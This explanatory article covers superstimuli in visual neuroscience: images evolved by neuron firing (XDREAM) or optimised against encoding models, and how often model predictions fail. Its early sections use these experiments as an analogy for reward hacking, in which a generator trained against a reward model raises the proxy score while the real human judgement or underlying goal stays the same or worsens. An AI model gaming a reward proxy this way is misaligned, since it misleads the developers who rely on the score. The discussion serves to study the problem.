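# Images optimised to drive brain responses and what they teach about reward hacking

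## Neurons, brain scans and models that predict their responses

Neurons in the visual parts of the brain respond more strongly to some images than to others. Neuroscientists have built artificial images, called superstimuli, that produce a stronger measured response in particular neurons than any natural image tested in the same experiment. They make superstimuli in two ways. In closed-loop evolution, they record from a neuron while an animal looks at images, keep the images that produced the most firing, vary them and repeat the process. In model-guided synthesis, they fit a model that predicts the neuron's response, then adjust an image until the predicted response is as high as they can get it.

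Model-guided synthesis is similar to how AI developers train image, video and text generators against models that predict how people will respond, for instance which of two pictures a person will prefer. In both cases, optimisation can produce something that gets a high predicted score but little response from the neuron or the person. Neuroscientists can check for this by showing the image and measuring the response. Their experiments are therefore a good way to learn how far one can optimise against a learned model of human response before its predictions become unreliable.

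### Firing rates and the visual areas

A neuron communicates in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured firing rates at 640 electrodes in the visual cortex of seven macaque monkeys. Each electrode picked up the voltage just outside the cells around it, and the researchers counted a spike whenever the filtered voltage crossed a threshold. Such a count usually combines spikes from a few neighbouring neurons. The monkeys held their gaze still while photographs appeared for 83 milliseconds each. Because a neuron responds a little differently each time it is shown the same photograph, the researchers averaged over repeated showings.

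Most of the signal from the eye enters the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the head. From there the ventral stream, the pathway that handles object recognition, runs forward through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, V1 neurons respond to short edges at particular angles, V4 contains neurons tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary, and inferotemporal neurons can be selective for more complex shapes. A neuron's receptive field, the patch of the visual field that affects it, gets larger from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex. This sequence is a simplification, because several routes from the eye bypass V1, according to Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*.

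Individual neurons respond less neatly than the labels on their brain areas suggest. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no shared meaning. One neuron might fire strongly for a centipede, a truck and a bridge, so an observer could not tell from strong firing alone which of the three the animal was looking at.

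### Voxels and regions of interest

Implanting electrodes takes surgery, so most studies in people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025), each voxel measured 3.2 by 3.2 by 2.6 millimetres, enough to hold a great many neurons. A typical dataset contains about 100,000 voxels, according to *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025). The blood signal peaks roughly five seconds after an image appears. Driving a voxel therefore means raising a slow, indirect average of neural activity, which is a weaker achievement than making a neuron fire.

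Researchers often group voxels into a region of interest and treat the group as one unit, usually by averaging the voxels' responses. They find these regions in each person with a short separate scan, called a localizer, that compares responses to different kinds of pictures. *An empirical investigation of the benefit of increasing the temporal resolution* defined the fusiform face area as the patch that responded more to faces than to houses, the parahippocampal place area as the patch that responded more to houses than to faces, and the extrastriate body area as the patch that responded more to bodies than to houses. The researchers found the place and body areas on both sides of the brain in all 17 participants, and the face area on both sides in 16.

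Each of these regions is named after the comparison used to locate it, and may have other functions too. *From localization to distribution* (Smekal, Beckers and colleagues, 2026), a review of the body area, notes that later research linked this area to a wide range of cognitive functions.

### Building an encoding model

An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the response of a neuron, voxel or brain region. Nearly all the models relevant here are built the same way, and Shinkle and Lescroart's is a convenient example.

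Brain data are too scarce to train a large neural network from scratch, so Shinkle and Lescroart started with Inception V3, a network already trained to classify photographs by the object in them. They fed it frames from film clips that volunteers had watched in the scanner and recorded the activity of 21 of its layers. They then reduced this to about 78,000 numbers, or features, per frame. Features from such networks help predict brain responses because the networks' layers roughly correspond to the visual areas. As Celeghin and colleagues describe, early layers predict V1 well, middle layers V4 and late layers inferotemporal cortex.

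The second step is a linear regression. The predicted response of a voxel is a weighted sum of the features, p(x) = f(x) · β, where f(x) is the list of features for image x and β the list of weights. Shinkle and Lescroart estimated the weights by ridge regression:

β = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X holds the features at one moment of the film, y holds the voxel's measured responses, I is the identity matrix and α is a penalty on large weights. One measurement every two seconds over two hours of film gives about 3,600 measurements, far fewer than the 78,000 features, so with α at zero, countless sets of weights would fit the measurements perfectly, including their noise. A larger α pulls the weights towards zero and keeps the model from fitting the noise. The researchers tried 15 values of α for each voxel and kept the one that predicted best on parts of the training data left out of the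 fit. They also shifted the features by two, four and six seconds to allow for the slow blood signal. Madan and colleagues used the same kind of regression to predict firing rates.

Finally, researchers test the model on stimuli they didn't use to fit it, in this case nine minutes of other clips. They usually score it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses. They often scale this score by the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that the brain responds differently to the same stimulus on different occasions.

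The models do well on this test. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) scanned four people, showing each of them 185 images at least 20 times. Their models of the face, place and body areas predicted responses to unseen images with an average correlation of 0.82. Professors who had published extensively on this part of the brain reached 0.77 with their own predictions, and untrained volunteers reached 0.64. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) built a much larger model, TRIBE v2, using more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. For groups of people who weren't in its training data, the model's prediction was closer to the group's average response than most individual members' own scans were.

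### Searching for an image, and the two gaps

Once a model exists, running it costs almost nothing. Ratan Murty and colleagues put about 3.5 million photographs through theirs and picked out those with the highest predicted responses. To go beyond existing photographs, researchers add a generator, a network that turns a code (a list of numbers) or a prompt into an image, video or text. The search then becomes

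x* = argmax p(G(z))

where z is the code, G(z) the image that the generator makes from it, and p the predicted response. The search runs over codes, and x* is the image from the best code it finds. Because G and p are both differentiable, a computer can work out which small change to each number in z would raise the prediction, make those changes, and repeat.

The choice of G determines which images the search can reach. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, used the BigGAN-deep generator and set it to favour realism over variety, so that the results would stay close to the photographs used to build their encoding model. The generator in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* is less constrained, and some codes produce images that resemble no object. Shinkle and Lescroart used no generator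 network. They adjusted the image's frequency components directly for 2,500 steps, so G only converted those components into pixels.

We need two quantities besides p(x). The measured response, r(x), is the activity recorded from the neuron, voxel or region when the subject views the image, and v(x) is what people take that response to indicate. For the face area, r is a change in blood oxygen averaged over some voxels, while v might be whether the person sees a face or, more ambitiously, whether the picture holds their attention.

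The first gap is between p and r, where the model predicts a large response and the brain gives a smaller one. A new measurement can reveal this gap. The second gap is between r and v, where the brain responds as strongly as predicted but the response no longer indicates what it used to. Because r and v have different units, this gap appears as r rising while v stays the same or falls. Someone has to measure v separately to detect it, because more scans of the same region will not reveal it.

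The same problem can arise in a call centre that pays its staff by the number of resolved calls its software logs. The managers want customers' problems solved, and the logged count is a proxy, a measurable score that people optimise in place of what they want. Staff can raise the count by helping customers faster. They can also raise it by hanging up on hard cases, if the software logs dropped calls as resolved, or by offering a quick fix that satisfies the customer today and fails tomorrow. Hanging up and the quick fix are both reward hacking, which means raising the proxy while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse. Hanging up exploits an error in the counter, as a search might exploit the gap between p and r. The quick fix exploits the gap between r and v, because the customer really did leave satisfied.

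In AI, the proxy is often a reward model, which is trained on human judgements. Developers use its score to train or steer a generator. The score corresponds to p, the judgement people would give if they saw the output corresponds to r, and whatever makes that judgement worth having corresponds to v.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

A correlation of 0.82 on unseen images may not justify trusting the model on other kinds of image. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) separates several levels of generalisation, and vision models are usually tested at only one of them, using new images from the same distribution as the training images. Optimising an image doesn't by itself keep it within that distribution, and it tends to produce stimuli unlike those that researchers used to fit the model.

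Even inside the distribution, the 0.82 correlation overstates the model's accuracy for this purpose, because much of it comes from telling faces or places from everything else. When Ratan Murty and colleagues looked only at images from each region's preferred category, the correlation dropped to 0.50. A search for the image that most excites the face area will soon be choosing among faces, where the lower figure applies.

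Accuracy can fall a long way when the test images differ only mildly from the training images, even if all of them are ordinary photographs. Madan and colleagues sorted their photographs by a simple property such as colour saturation or contrast, fitted models on the lower three quarters using features from eight different networks, and tested them on the top quarter. In the best case the model kept 66% of the accuracy it had on a random held-out sample, and in the worst case, on the most saturated photographs, it kept 20%. Some of that loss may be an artefact, since correlations tend to shrink when the test images vary less. But accuracy also fell as the test images moved further from the nearest training image, which is what a real failure to generalise would produce.

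Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, tested models on images further from the training data. Eight people who had already viewed thousands of natural scenes in the scanner returned to view 284 artificial images, including gratings, coloured noise and single words. Models fitted on the scenes predicted responses to the artificial images less well. Noisy data cannot explain the drop, because the artificial images produced more reliable responses than the scenes had. Two encoders, one built on an older network called AlexNet and the other on a newer vision transformer, differed by at most 10 percentage points of explained variance on held-out scenes, but by up to 25 points on the artificial images. In the early visual areas, the AlexNet encoder was ahead on scenes but behind on artificial images, so anyone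 using held-out scores to choose a model of those areas to optimise against would have chosen the one that predicted responses to the artificial images less well.

TRIBE v2 is the best evidence on the other side, because it shows that a large encoder can cope with a format quite unlike its training material. d'Ascoli and colleagues fitted it mostly on films, short videos and spoken stories, then tested it on classic laboratory experiments that show a single picture for one second every eight seconds. Its predictions correctly located the brain areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. But this success was in predicting differences between whole categories of picture, averaged over many examples. An optimiser needs the model to rank individual images correctly at the very top of the response range, and a model can pass the category test without being able to do that.

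The model's form adds to the difficulty. A weighted sum keeps rising as a feature with a positive weight grows, but a neuron has a maximum firing rate. The data also barely constrain the weight of a feature that hardly varied among the training images.

Madan and colleagues chose their test photographs for being saturated or high in contrast, and Gifford and colleagues chose their gratings and words in advance. Neither group chose images because the model scored them highly. An optimiser does, so it favours images that the model overrates. A search guided by the neuron's own firing, as in the first evolved images, doesn't use p, so it can't exploit a gap between p and r.

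## Images evolved by a neuron's own firing

To call an image a superstimulus is to make a claim about measurements. Let N be the set of natural images that the researchers showed the animal. An image x is a superstimulus for a neuron if

r(x) > max r(n), for all n in N

where r is the measured response. The claim holds only for that neuron, for that way of measuring its response, and for the natural images that happen to be in N. If a model predicts the large response and nobody has measured it, x is only a predicted superstimulus.

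### Supernormal stimuli and adversarial examples

Biologists who study animal behaviour use a similar term, supernormal stimulus, for an exaggerated version of a signal that normally triggers a behaviour. Herring gull chicks peck at a parent's bill to get food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that an extremely long, thin model of a bill drew more responses from chicks than a normal one, as Hailman notes in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes another classic experiment, in which adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg", although its colour and shape were wrong.

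These experiments measure the behaviour of a whole animal, and that behaviour has a known use. A chick that pecks at a stick gets no food, so the pecking (r) does not lead to feeding (v). A superstimulus for a neuron is defined only by the firing it causes. Researchers can find one without knowing what the firing is for, and it may not change the animal's behaviour. Tinbergen also had to guess which feature of the bill to exaggerate, whereas closed-loop evolution starts from random textures without such a guess.

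An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, point out that such attacks search among minute changes to a picture, while their own method searches all the images a generator can produce. An adversarial example also depends on the classifier making a mistake, and a firing rate can't be mistaken in that sense. Some tiny perturbations alter human perception too, but that is a separate question from how strongly an image can drive a neuron.

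### How XDREAM breeds images

Charles Connor and colleagues pioneered using a neuron's firing to guide a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, mixes them and changes them at random. From 2008 onwards, they evolved shapes for neurons in V4 and inferotemporal cortex from a fixed family, such as solid forms that vary in the curvature and orientation of their surfaces. These shapes are easy to describe, but the search can't produce images outside the family.

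In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replaced the family of shapes with a generator that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained on more than a million photographs. The generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image 256 pixels square. They called their method XDREAM, after DeepDream, a technique for finding images that excite units in an artificial network. DeepDream relies on the network's internal weights, but XDREAM uses only the response, which is all an electrode can supply.

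Each experiment repeated the same cycle:

1. The generator turns 40 codes into 40 images. In the first generation these are blurry grey textures.
2. The monkey looks at a fixed spot while each image appears once, for 100 milliseconds, over the neuron's receptive field. Forty reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings, appear among them.
3. The computer scores each code by the neuron's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after its image appeared, minus the rate in the first 60 milliseconds, before the image could have had an effect.
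4. The ten codes with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged.
5. The computer breeds 30 new codes to make up the number.

For each new code, the computer picks two parents at random, favouring codes that produced more firing. The probability of picking code i is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/2) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/2)

where zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its score lies above the generation's average. A code two standard deviations above the average is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as an average one. The new code takes roughly three quarters of its numbers from one parent and a quarter from the other. Each number then has a one in four chance of a random change.

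The researchers showed the images from the ten surviving codes again alongside the new ones and rescored them, so a code that had scored well by luck was likely to lose its place in the next round. They ran up to 250 generations in one to three hours, stopping when the monkey would no longer keep its gaze still.

### A trial run on artificial units

Ponce and colleagues first tried the method on units in CaffeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers can compute a unit's response to any number of images, so they can compare evolved images with far more photographs than they could show an animal. The team evolved images for 100 units in each of four layers, allowing 10,000 presentations per unit, and compared the results with all 1,431,167 photographs in the ImageNet collection. In all four layers, most of the evolved images activated their unit more than any photograph did.

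Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, give a typical example, a unit in CaffeNet's output layer that detects goldfish. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best in the whole collection, a picture of a goldfish, gave 40.55. The evolved image gave 72.42. The method also worked on most layers of five other networks trained on ImageNet, and on a network trained on scenes instead of objects. It did not reliably beat the photographs in the early layers of two networks.

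Real neurons are noisier than artificial units. To imitate this, Xiao and Kreiman replaced each unit's output with a random spike count, averaging about 20 spikes for a good image. The search still found superstimuli in two of the five layers they tested, but in CaffeNet's output layer it did no better than a random sample of photographs. So when an experiment on a real neuron finds no superstimulus, the search may have missed one because of noise.

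Final activations varied by less than 10% across ten random choices of starting images. Starting from the 20 photographs that activated the unit most gave slightly better results in the deeper layers, so the ordinary search doesn't always reach the best image the generator can make.

### What happened in the monkeys

Ponce and colleagues then ran 46 experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys, recording from either one neuron or a small cluster. In 45 of them, the response to the evolved images changed significantly over the session. The average rise in each animal was between 25 and 84 spikes per second. Responses to the unchanging reference images barely changed or fell slightly.

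In one example session, the neuron Ri-10 at first fired more for the reference images than for the grey textures. By the end, its response to the evolved images had risen by about 52 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images had fallen by about 16, probably because the neuron had adapted to them. The final images showed a brown object topped by a smaller, rounded pink or brown patch with dark spots. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same neuron on other days, they got similar but not identical images. Among 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded best to monkeys' faces and torsos.

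An evolved image is a superstimulus only if it drives the neuron more strongly than the best natural image does, so a response that rises during the search isn't enough. The highest response to an evolved image was significantly greater than the highest response to a natural one in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the two didn't differ significantly. The evidence that a neuron's firing can guide a search is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the search usually produces a superstimulus.

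At site Ge-7, one of the few where natural images evoked stronger responses than evolved ones, the most effective photographs showed a member of the animal-care staff in a protective mask and gown, someone the monkeys saw every day. Responses to these photographs were higher than responses to the evolved images by an average of four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. The evolved image somewhat resembled the same masked person, although the search had started from grey textures.

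Ponce and colleagues also ran the method in V1, where they could check the results independently. They used striped patterns to measure which edge angles each site preferred, then compared these with the angles in the evolved images. The average correlation was 0.59, against 0.01 for shuffled data, and the match was significant in five of six experiments.

The method also worked on coarser signals. In three monkeys, the researchers scored images by the average response across all the sites on an implanted array (up to 32). The average rose, and so did the response at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in the three animals. An fMRI voxel also averages over many neurons, so this gives some reason to expect that images can drive a whole region.

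### No predictor in the loop

This procedure scores each image by the measured firing of the neuron under study, and the generator only affects which images the search can reach. Errors in a predictive model therefore cannot explain the gain in firing.

Luck is a more serious alternative, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be inflated by chance. It can't explain the rise over a session, because Ponce and colleagues tracked the average response to all 40 images in each generation, including new ones not yet selected. Luck does affect the comparison of maxima, which used single showings, but the researchers showed as many reference images as evolved ones, so chance was about as likely to inflate one maximum as the other. When they retested Ri-10 two days later, showing each image 10 to 12 times, the images evolved later still produced larger responses than the earlier ones.

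The same researchers also tested images optimised against a model's predictions instead of recorded firing. They recorded responses to natural images at two sites in one monkey and fitted encoding models to them, using features from the network AlexNet. They then optimised images against these models in three ways. Two adjusted pixels directly, and the third searched the codes of the same generator that XDREAM used. They showed the monkey these images and the evolved ones at least 25 times each.

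The evolved images produced significantly more firing than the images optimised against the models. The models had predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but they predicted too little firing for the evolved images and too much for the model-optimised ones. The model-guided search produced less firing even when it used the same generator, so the generator can't fully explain the difference. This was a small test with fairly simple models, though, and other groups had by then used model-guided synthesis successfully in V1 and V4.

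Measuring a neuron's response to every candidate image limits researchers to perhaps 10,000 images in a session, while an encoding model can score as many as they like. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two approaches.

### Why an unnatural image can win

Evolved images look less natural than photographs, yet visual neurons respond to them more. Ponce and colleagues suggest that a neuron's firing depends on where an image falls along an axis, meaning a property that helps to tell things apart, rather than on whether a particular thing is present. Suppose a neuron fires more when a face has larger, darker eyes. A picture with larger, darker eyes than any real face would then excite the neuron more than any face the animal had seen. On this account, evolved images lie further along such axes than natural images do.

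One of their experiments fits this account. After evolving an image, they searched up to 100,300 photographs for the ten most similar to it, the ten least similar and ten in between, using AlexNet's features to measure similarity. The neurons responded most to the evolved images, less to the similar photographs, and least to the other two groups. Responses therefore seem to grow as an image becomes more like the evolved one, and to keep growing beyond the most similar photograph.

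A neuron's response doesn't keep rising indefinitely as an image changes in one direction. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, varied evolved images in small steps and found bell-shaped responses, falling on either side of a peak. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* explains why other researchers had sometimes found responses that only climb. The study varied the final image of each evolution along 10 to 20 directions. When the evolution had driven firing high, 52% of the directions that affected the neuron gave a bell shape and 12% gave a steady ramp. When it hadn't, the figures were 25% and 36%. A ramp may therefore be one side of a bell shape whose peak the search never reached. A weighted-sum encoding model has no such peak, so it can keep predicting larger responses after the neuron's have started to fall.

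Neurons also seem less tolerant of changes to an image when they are firing near the top of their range. Inferotemporal neurons usually keep their order of preference among images when the images move, shrink or turn. Ponce and colleagues showed two monkeys three natural and three evolved images at three positions, three sizes and four angles. The neurons' order of preference was less stable for the evolved images than for the natural ones. A superstimulus may therefore lose some of its advantage when its size or position changes.

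### The best of a finite set

Critics can object that "the best natural image" means only the best one tested. Ponce and colleagues compared their evolved images with sets of 108 or 2,550 natural images, a tiny sample of what a monkey could see. An untested photograph might drive the neuron more strongly than the evolved image does.

At site Ge-7, the natural images that drew the strongest responses were pictures of one masked person from the monkeys' own building. A standard collection of photographs would have left that person out, and the evolved image might then have been mistaken for a superstimulus.

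The choice of natural images matters at other sites too, because a well-chosen set of photographs is much harder to beat than an arbitrary one, at least in the areas that respond to complex shapes. In the roughly 250 evolutions of *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, the reference images were already known to excite the site under study. In V1 and the neighbouring area V2, the final evolved images drew stronger responses than the reference images in 97% of experiments in one monkey and 89% in the other. In V4 the figures were 79% and 67%, and in inferotemporal cortex only 61% and 55%.

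However, adding more photographs at random raises the best activation very slowly. Xiao and Kreiman found that it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. For the goldfish unit, going from 10,000 photographs to 1.4 million added about 10 to the best activation, and the evolved image was another 32 above that. If each further 140-fold increase added 10 more, matching the evolved image would take something like ten trillion photographs. This is a crude extrapolation from one artificial unit, but it suggests that a somewhat larger random sample would seldom change the result.

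The search for similar photographs is better evidence about real neurons because it targeted the natural images most likely to produce strong firing. Even the closest matches among tens of thousands of photographs produced less firing than the evolved images.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that evolved images excite neurons more than anything in nature does, which no experiment could establish. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a search guided by a neuron's firing can, within a few hours, find images that excite some neurons more than any of thousands of photographs do.

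### What the evolved images contain

The evolved images differ between visual areas in ways that match what neuroscientists already knew. *Visual prototypes* reports that sites in V1 and V2 tended to produce black and white contours, while sites in V4 tended to produce more curves. Images from inferotemporal cortex had features resembling parts of faces, bodies and fruit, such as rounded pink outlines around dark, eye-like spots.

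The evolved images are also fairly simple. The same researchers measured an image's complexity as the share of its frequency components needed to reconstruct it. The median was about 0.16 for evolved images and 0.49 for photographs. When they scrambled the evolved images' codes, so that the generator produced images without guidance from a neuron, the median was about 0.22. The evolved images were simpler than the generator's usual output, so the neurons weren't just responding to more detail. Classic laboratory stimuli are simpler still, with medians of 0.03 or less.

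When the monkeys viewed photographs freely, the patches they looked at first were slightly more similar to the evolved images than other patches were. The similarity scores were about 0.47 versus 0.42 in one monkey and 0.46 versus 0.41 in the other. This doesn't show that the monkeys would prefer to look at the evolved images themselves, which the researchers didn't test here.

Much of an evolved image's appearance comes from the generator. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically* reports 154 pairs of evolutions, with both searches in a pair run for the same site. One search used the generator from the 2019 experiments, which tends to make texture-like images, and the other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. In V1, firing rose significantly in all ten texture searches and in none of the ten object searches. In V4, it rose significantly in 37 of 38 texture searches and 20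 of 38 object searches. In the posterior part of inferotemporal cortex, the counts were nearly equal, at 67 and 65 out of 106. A search may therefore fail only because the generator can't easily make what the neuron responds to.

Two very different pictures could excite the same site equally. In one pair, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the object search ended with a bird-like creature on grass, its neck curved in a similar way. Across all the pairs, images evolved for the same site were only slightly more alike than images evolved for different sites (average similarity 0.414 versus 0.397). The researchers conclude that these neurons respond to local features that can appear in many different objects.

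Some inferotemporal neurons, called face neurons, respond more to faces than to other objects, but an image can make them fire strongly without looking much like a face. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022), Bardon, Xiao and colleagues asked people to judge images evolved for these neurons. Natural images that excited the neurons more also looked more like faces to the judges, but this relationship disappeared among the evolved images. The evolved images produced strong firing, yet people gave them low ratings for resemblance to a face, only slightly higher than those for images evolved for other neurons.

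If v is whether a picture looks like a face, this result shows a gap between r, the neuron's firing, and v. Firing predicted v fairly well among natural images but stopped doing so once the researchers optimised images for it, even though they measured every response directly and used no encoding model in the search. The neurons were from monkeys and the raters were people, so a species difference could explain part of the mismatch. But the same difference was present for the natural images, where firing and ratings were correlated.

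## Images designed from a model of the neuron

In model-guided synthesis, researchers record a neuron's responses to a few thousand photographs, fit an encoding model to those responses and use the model to guide the search for new images. They then record from the same neuron while the animal looks at the finished images. This saves recording time because the animal doesn't see the candidates tried during the search.

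### Following the gradient from noise

The search usually starts from random noise and changes every pixel a little at each step, in whichever direction raises the predicted response:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇p(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, and η sets the size of each step. The gradient ∇p(xₜ) is how fast the prediction would rise as each pixel became brighter. It gives the effect of every pixel at once, so this method doesn't have to find good changes by trial and error, as evolution does.

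Most groups constrain the search. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) took 256 steps for each neuron and held the image's overall contrast fixed, so the search couldn't raise the prediction just by making light areas lighter and dark areas darker. At each step they averaged the gradient over four slightly shifted copies of the image, which favours features that still raise the prediction when the image moves a little.

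In the small trial by Ponce and colleagues, images made from a model produced less firing than evolved ones. Two larger experiments, also published in 2019, had more success with this approach.

### Two kinds of control in V4

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo set out to control activity in V4. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they began with a network that had learned to recognise objects from more than a million photographs. They showed the same images to animals and to the network, and used the responses to match each recorded neuron to a node in the network, working with 5 to 40 neurons at a time.

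Their first goal, which they called stretching, was to drive a chosen neuron far beyond the activity that natural images usually produce. The synthetic images resembled no natural object. On average, the neurons were about 40% more active when the animals viewed these images than when they viewed natural images like those used to train the model. A later reanalysis examined the same recordings site by site.

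The second goal was to drive one neuron as hard as possible while keeping its neighbours quiet. This is harder because an image that excites V4 neurons in general would fail. For most of the neurons tested, the researchers raised the target's activity with little increase in the others. The model must have captured something about what distinguished each neuron from its neighbours.

The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural images, but about 54% accurate for the synthetic images designed from it. The researchers didn't refit the model with the new recordings in this study, but planned to do so later.

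### Inception loops in the mouse

The other 2019 experiment, in mouse V1, used a procedure the researchers called an inception loop. On the first day they showed awake mice 5,000 photographs for half a second each, while a microscope tracked a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in each of five mice this way. Overnight they trained a network on the recordings and used it to design images. Over the following days they found the same neurons again, using a three-dimensional scan of the tissue, and showed the mice the designed images.

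They trained their model's three layers of features directly on the neurons' responses, whereas the models described so far borrowed features from a network trained to classify photographs. They also gave the model the animal's eye position, pupil size and running speed, all of which affect how strongly mouse neurons respond. Its predictions scored about 78% of the maximum that the noise in the recordings allowed.

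For each of 150 neurons per mouse, the researchers used the model's gradient to find a most exciting input, the image with the highest predicted response. They chose neurons that responded reliably and that the model predicted reasonably well, so the results don't describe V1 as a whole. Starting the search from different noise images produced similar results. Many of the final images contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, unlike the patch of soft parallel stripes at a particular angle that textbooks say V1 neurons prefer.

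They then compared each neuron's measured response to its most exciting input with its response to several rival images. One came from a simpler model that had the same structure but combined pixels only linearly. Another was the best striped patch the main model could find. For a natural rival, they used the main model to choose the best of 5,000 new photographs, then cropped it to match the most exciting input in size, position and contrast. They also showed that photograph uncropped.

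| Rival image | Neurons tested | Responded more to the most exciting input | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's best image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The cropped photograph is the fairest natural comparison because it differs from the synthetic image only in content. About a third of the neurons responded significantly more to the synthetic image. Eleven responded significantly more to the photograph, compared with about four expected by chance. The method therefore produced superstimuli for some neurons but not all, at least relative to the photographs shown. The photographs that drove stronger responses also closely resembled the synthetic images, which suggests that these neurons respond to patterns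 common in natural scenes.

### When photographs get a proper search

Researchers have since run inception loops in macaque V4. In each session they recorded responses to at least 9,000 photographs, fitted a model, picked the six neurons whose responses it predicted best and made an image for each. On the same day, they showed the monkey these images and the seven crops from 5,000 new photographs that the model predicted would produce the most firing. Across 55 neurons from one monkey, the synthetic images consistently produced more firing than the crops, although the two looked alike.

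A search of 5,000 photographs is still quite small. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, searched 500,000. They first trained a large model of V4 on 44 recording sessions from three monkeys, covering about 78,000 images. After correction for noise, it explained about 60% of the variation in responses, compared with about 40% for the usual method of weighting features from an object-recognition network. They then used the large model's predicted responses to 12 million photographs to train a separate small model for each neuron. The small models had about 5,000 times fewer parameters and were almost as accurate.

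In later sessions, the monkeys viewed the images that these small models predicted would drive the strongest responses. The best photographs from the collection drove V4 neurons to about 2.4 times their average response to a random photograph, and the synthetic images drove them to about 2.5 times. The models had predicted clearly stronger responses to the synthetic images, but the best photographs tended to do just as well. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the models were overconfident about images unlike natural ones, and that neuroscientists shouldn't rule out searching large collections of photographs.

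This result complicates the 40% figure from the MIT experiment, because an encoding model can also be used to find natural images that drive strong responses, and these are harder for a synthetic image to outperform. The larger collection of natural images may explain why Cowley and colleagues found so little advantage for synthetic images, while the V4 inception loop experiments found a consistent one. But those experiments also used crops matched to the synthetic image and tested only the neurons that the model predicted best, so collection size may not be the only reason.

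### Images that quieten a neuron

The same search can also minimise the predicted response. Many visual neurons fire steadily when the animal looks at nothing in particular, so an image can push their firing lower than a blank grey screen would.

Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, tested this in macaque V4. They ran 500,000 photographs through a model of each neuron, kept the ten with the highest and the ten with the lowest predicted responses, and showed both sets in a later session along with hundreds of random photographs. For a typical neuron, the median response to the top ten exceeded 98.5% of its responses to random photographs, while the median response to the bottom ten exceeded 5.5%. Neurons also fired less during the bottom ten than during the blank grey screen that followed, so these photographs suppressed activity. Many of them were as vivid as the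 photographs that excited the neurons.

The models were therefore nearly as good at finding the images that drew the weakest responses as those that drew the strongest, but this doesn't hold for every kind of neuron. Karantzas and colleagues recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques and separated sparse neurons, which respond strongly to a few images and barely at all to the rest, from neurons whose responses are more evenly spread. From 75 or 150 held-out images, they took the ones with the highest and lowest predicted responses and checked where each ranked in the recorded responses. For the evenly spread neurons, the two images ranked near the top and bottom, as predicted. For the sparse neurons, the image with the lowest prediction could rank almost anywhere, because there is little difference between their weakest responses for a model to predict.

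Karantzas and colleagues also synthesised images to minimise or maximise each neuron's response, but instead of showing these to the animals, they scored them with a validation encoder, a second encoding model that played no part in the search. The predicted responses were again extreme, even in V4, where the second model had a completely different architecture. The images are therefore unlikely to exploit a quirk of one network. But both models learned from the same recordings, so they could share errors about kinds of image that the recordings didn't cover. The recorded evidence for suppression comes from photographs, and the suppressive effect of the synthetic images is still only a prediction.

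*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes its check as "closed loop", although the check runs entirely on a model's predictions, with no new recordings from neurons. It turns a verbal description of what a V1 or V4 neuron responds to into prompts for a text-to-image generator, then tests whether the resulting pictures have the expected effect on the model's predictions. It tries many rotations and other adjustments of each picture and ranks the best version as a percentile among the model's predictions for 1.2 million photographs. A high percentile indicates that the description matches the model, but doesn't show that the neuron would respond in the same way. Keeping the best of many versions also favours any version whose response the model happens to overestimate.

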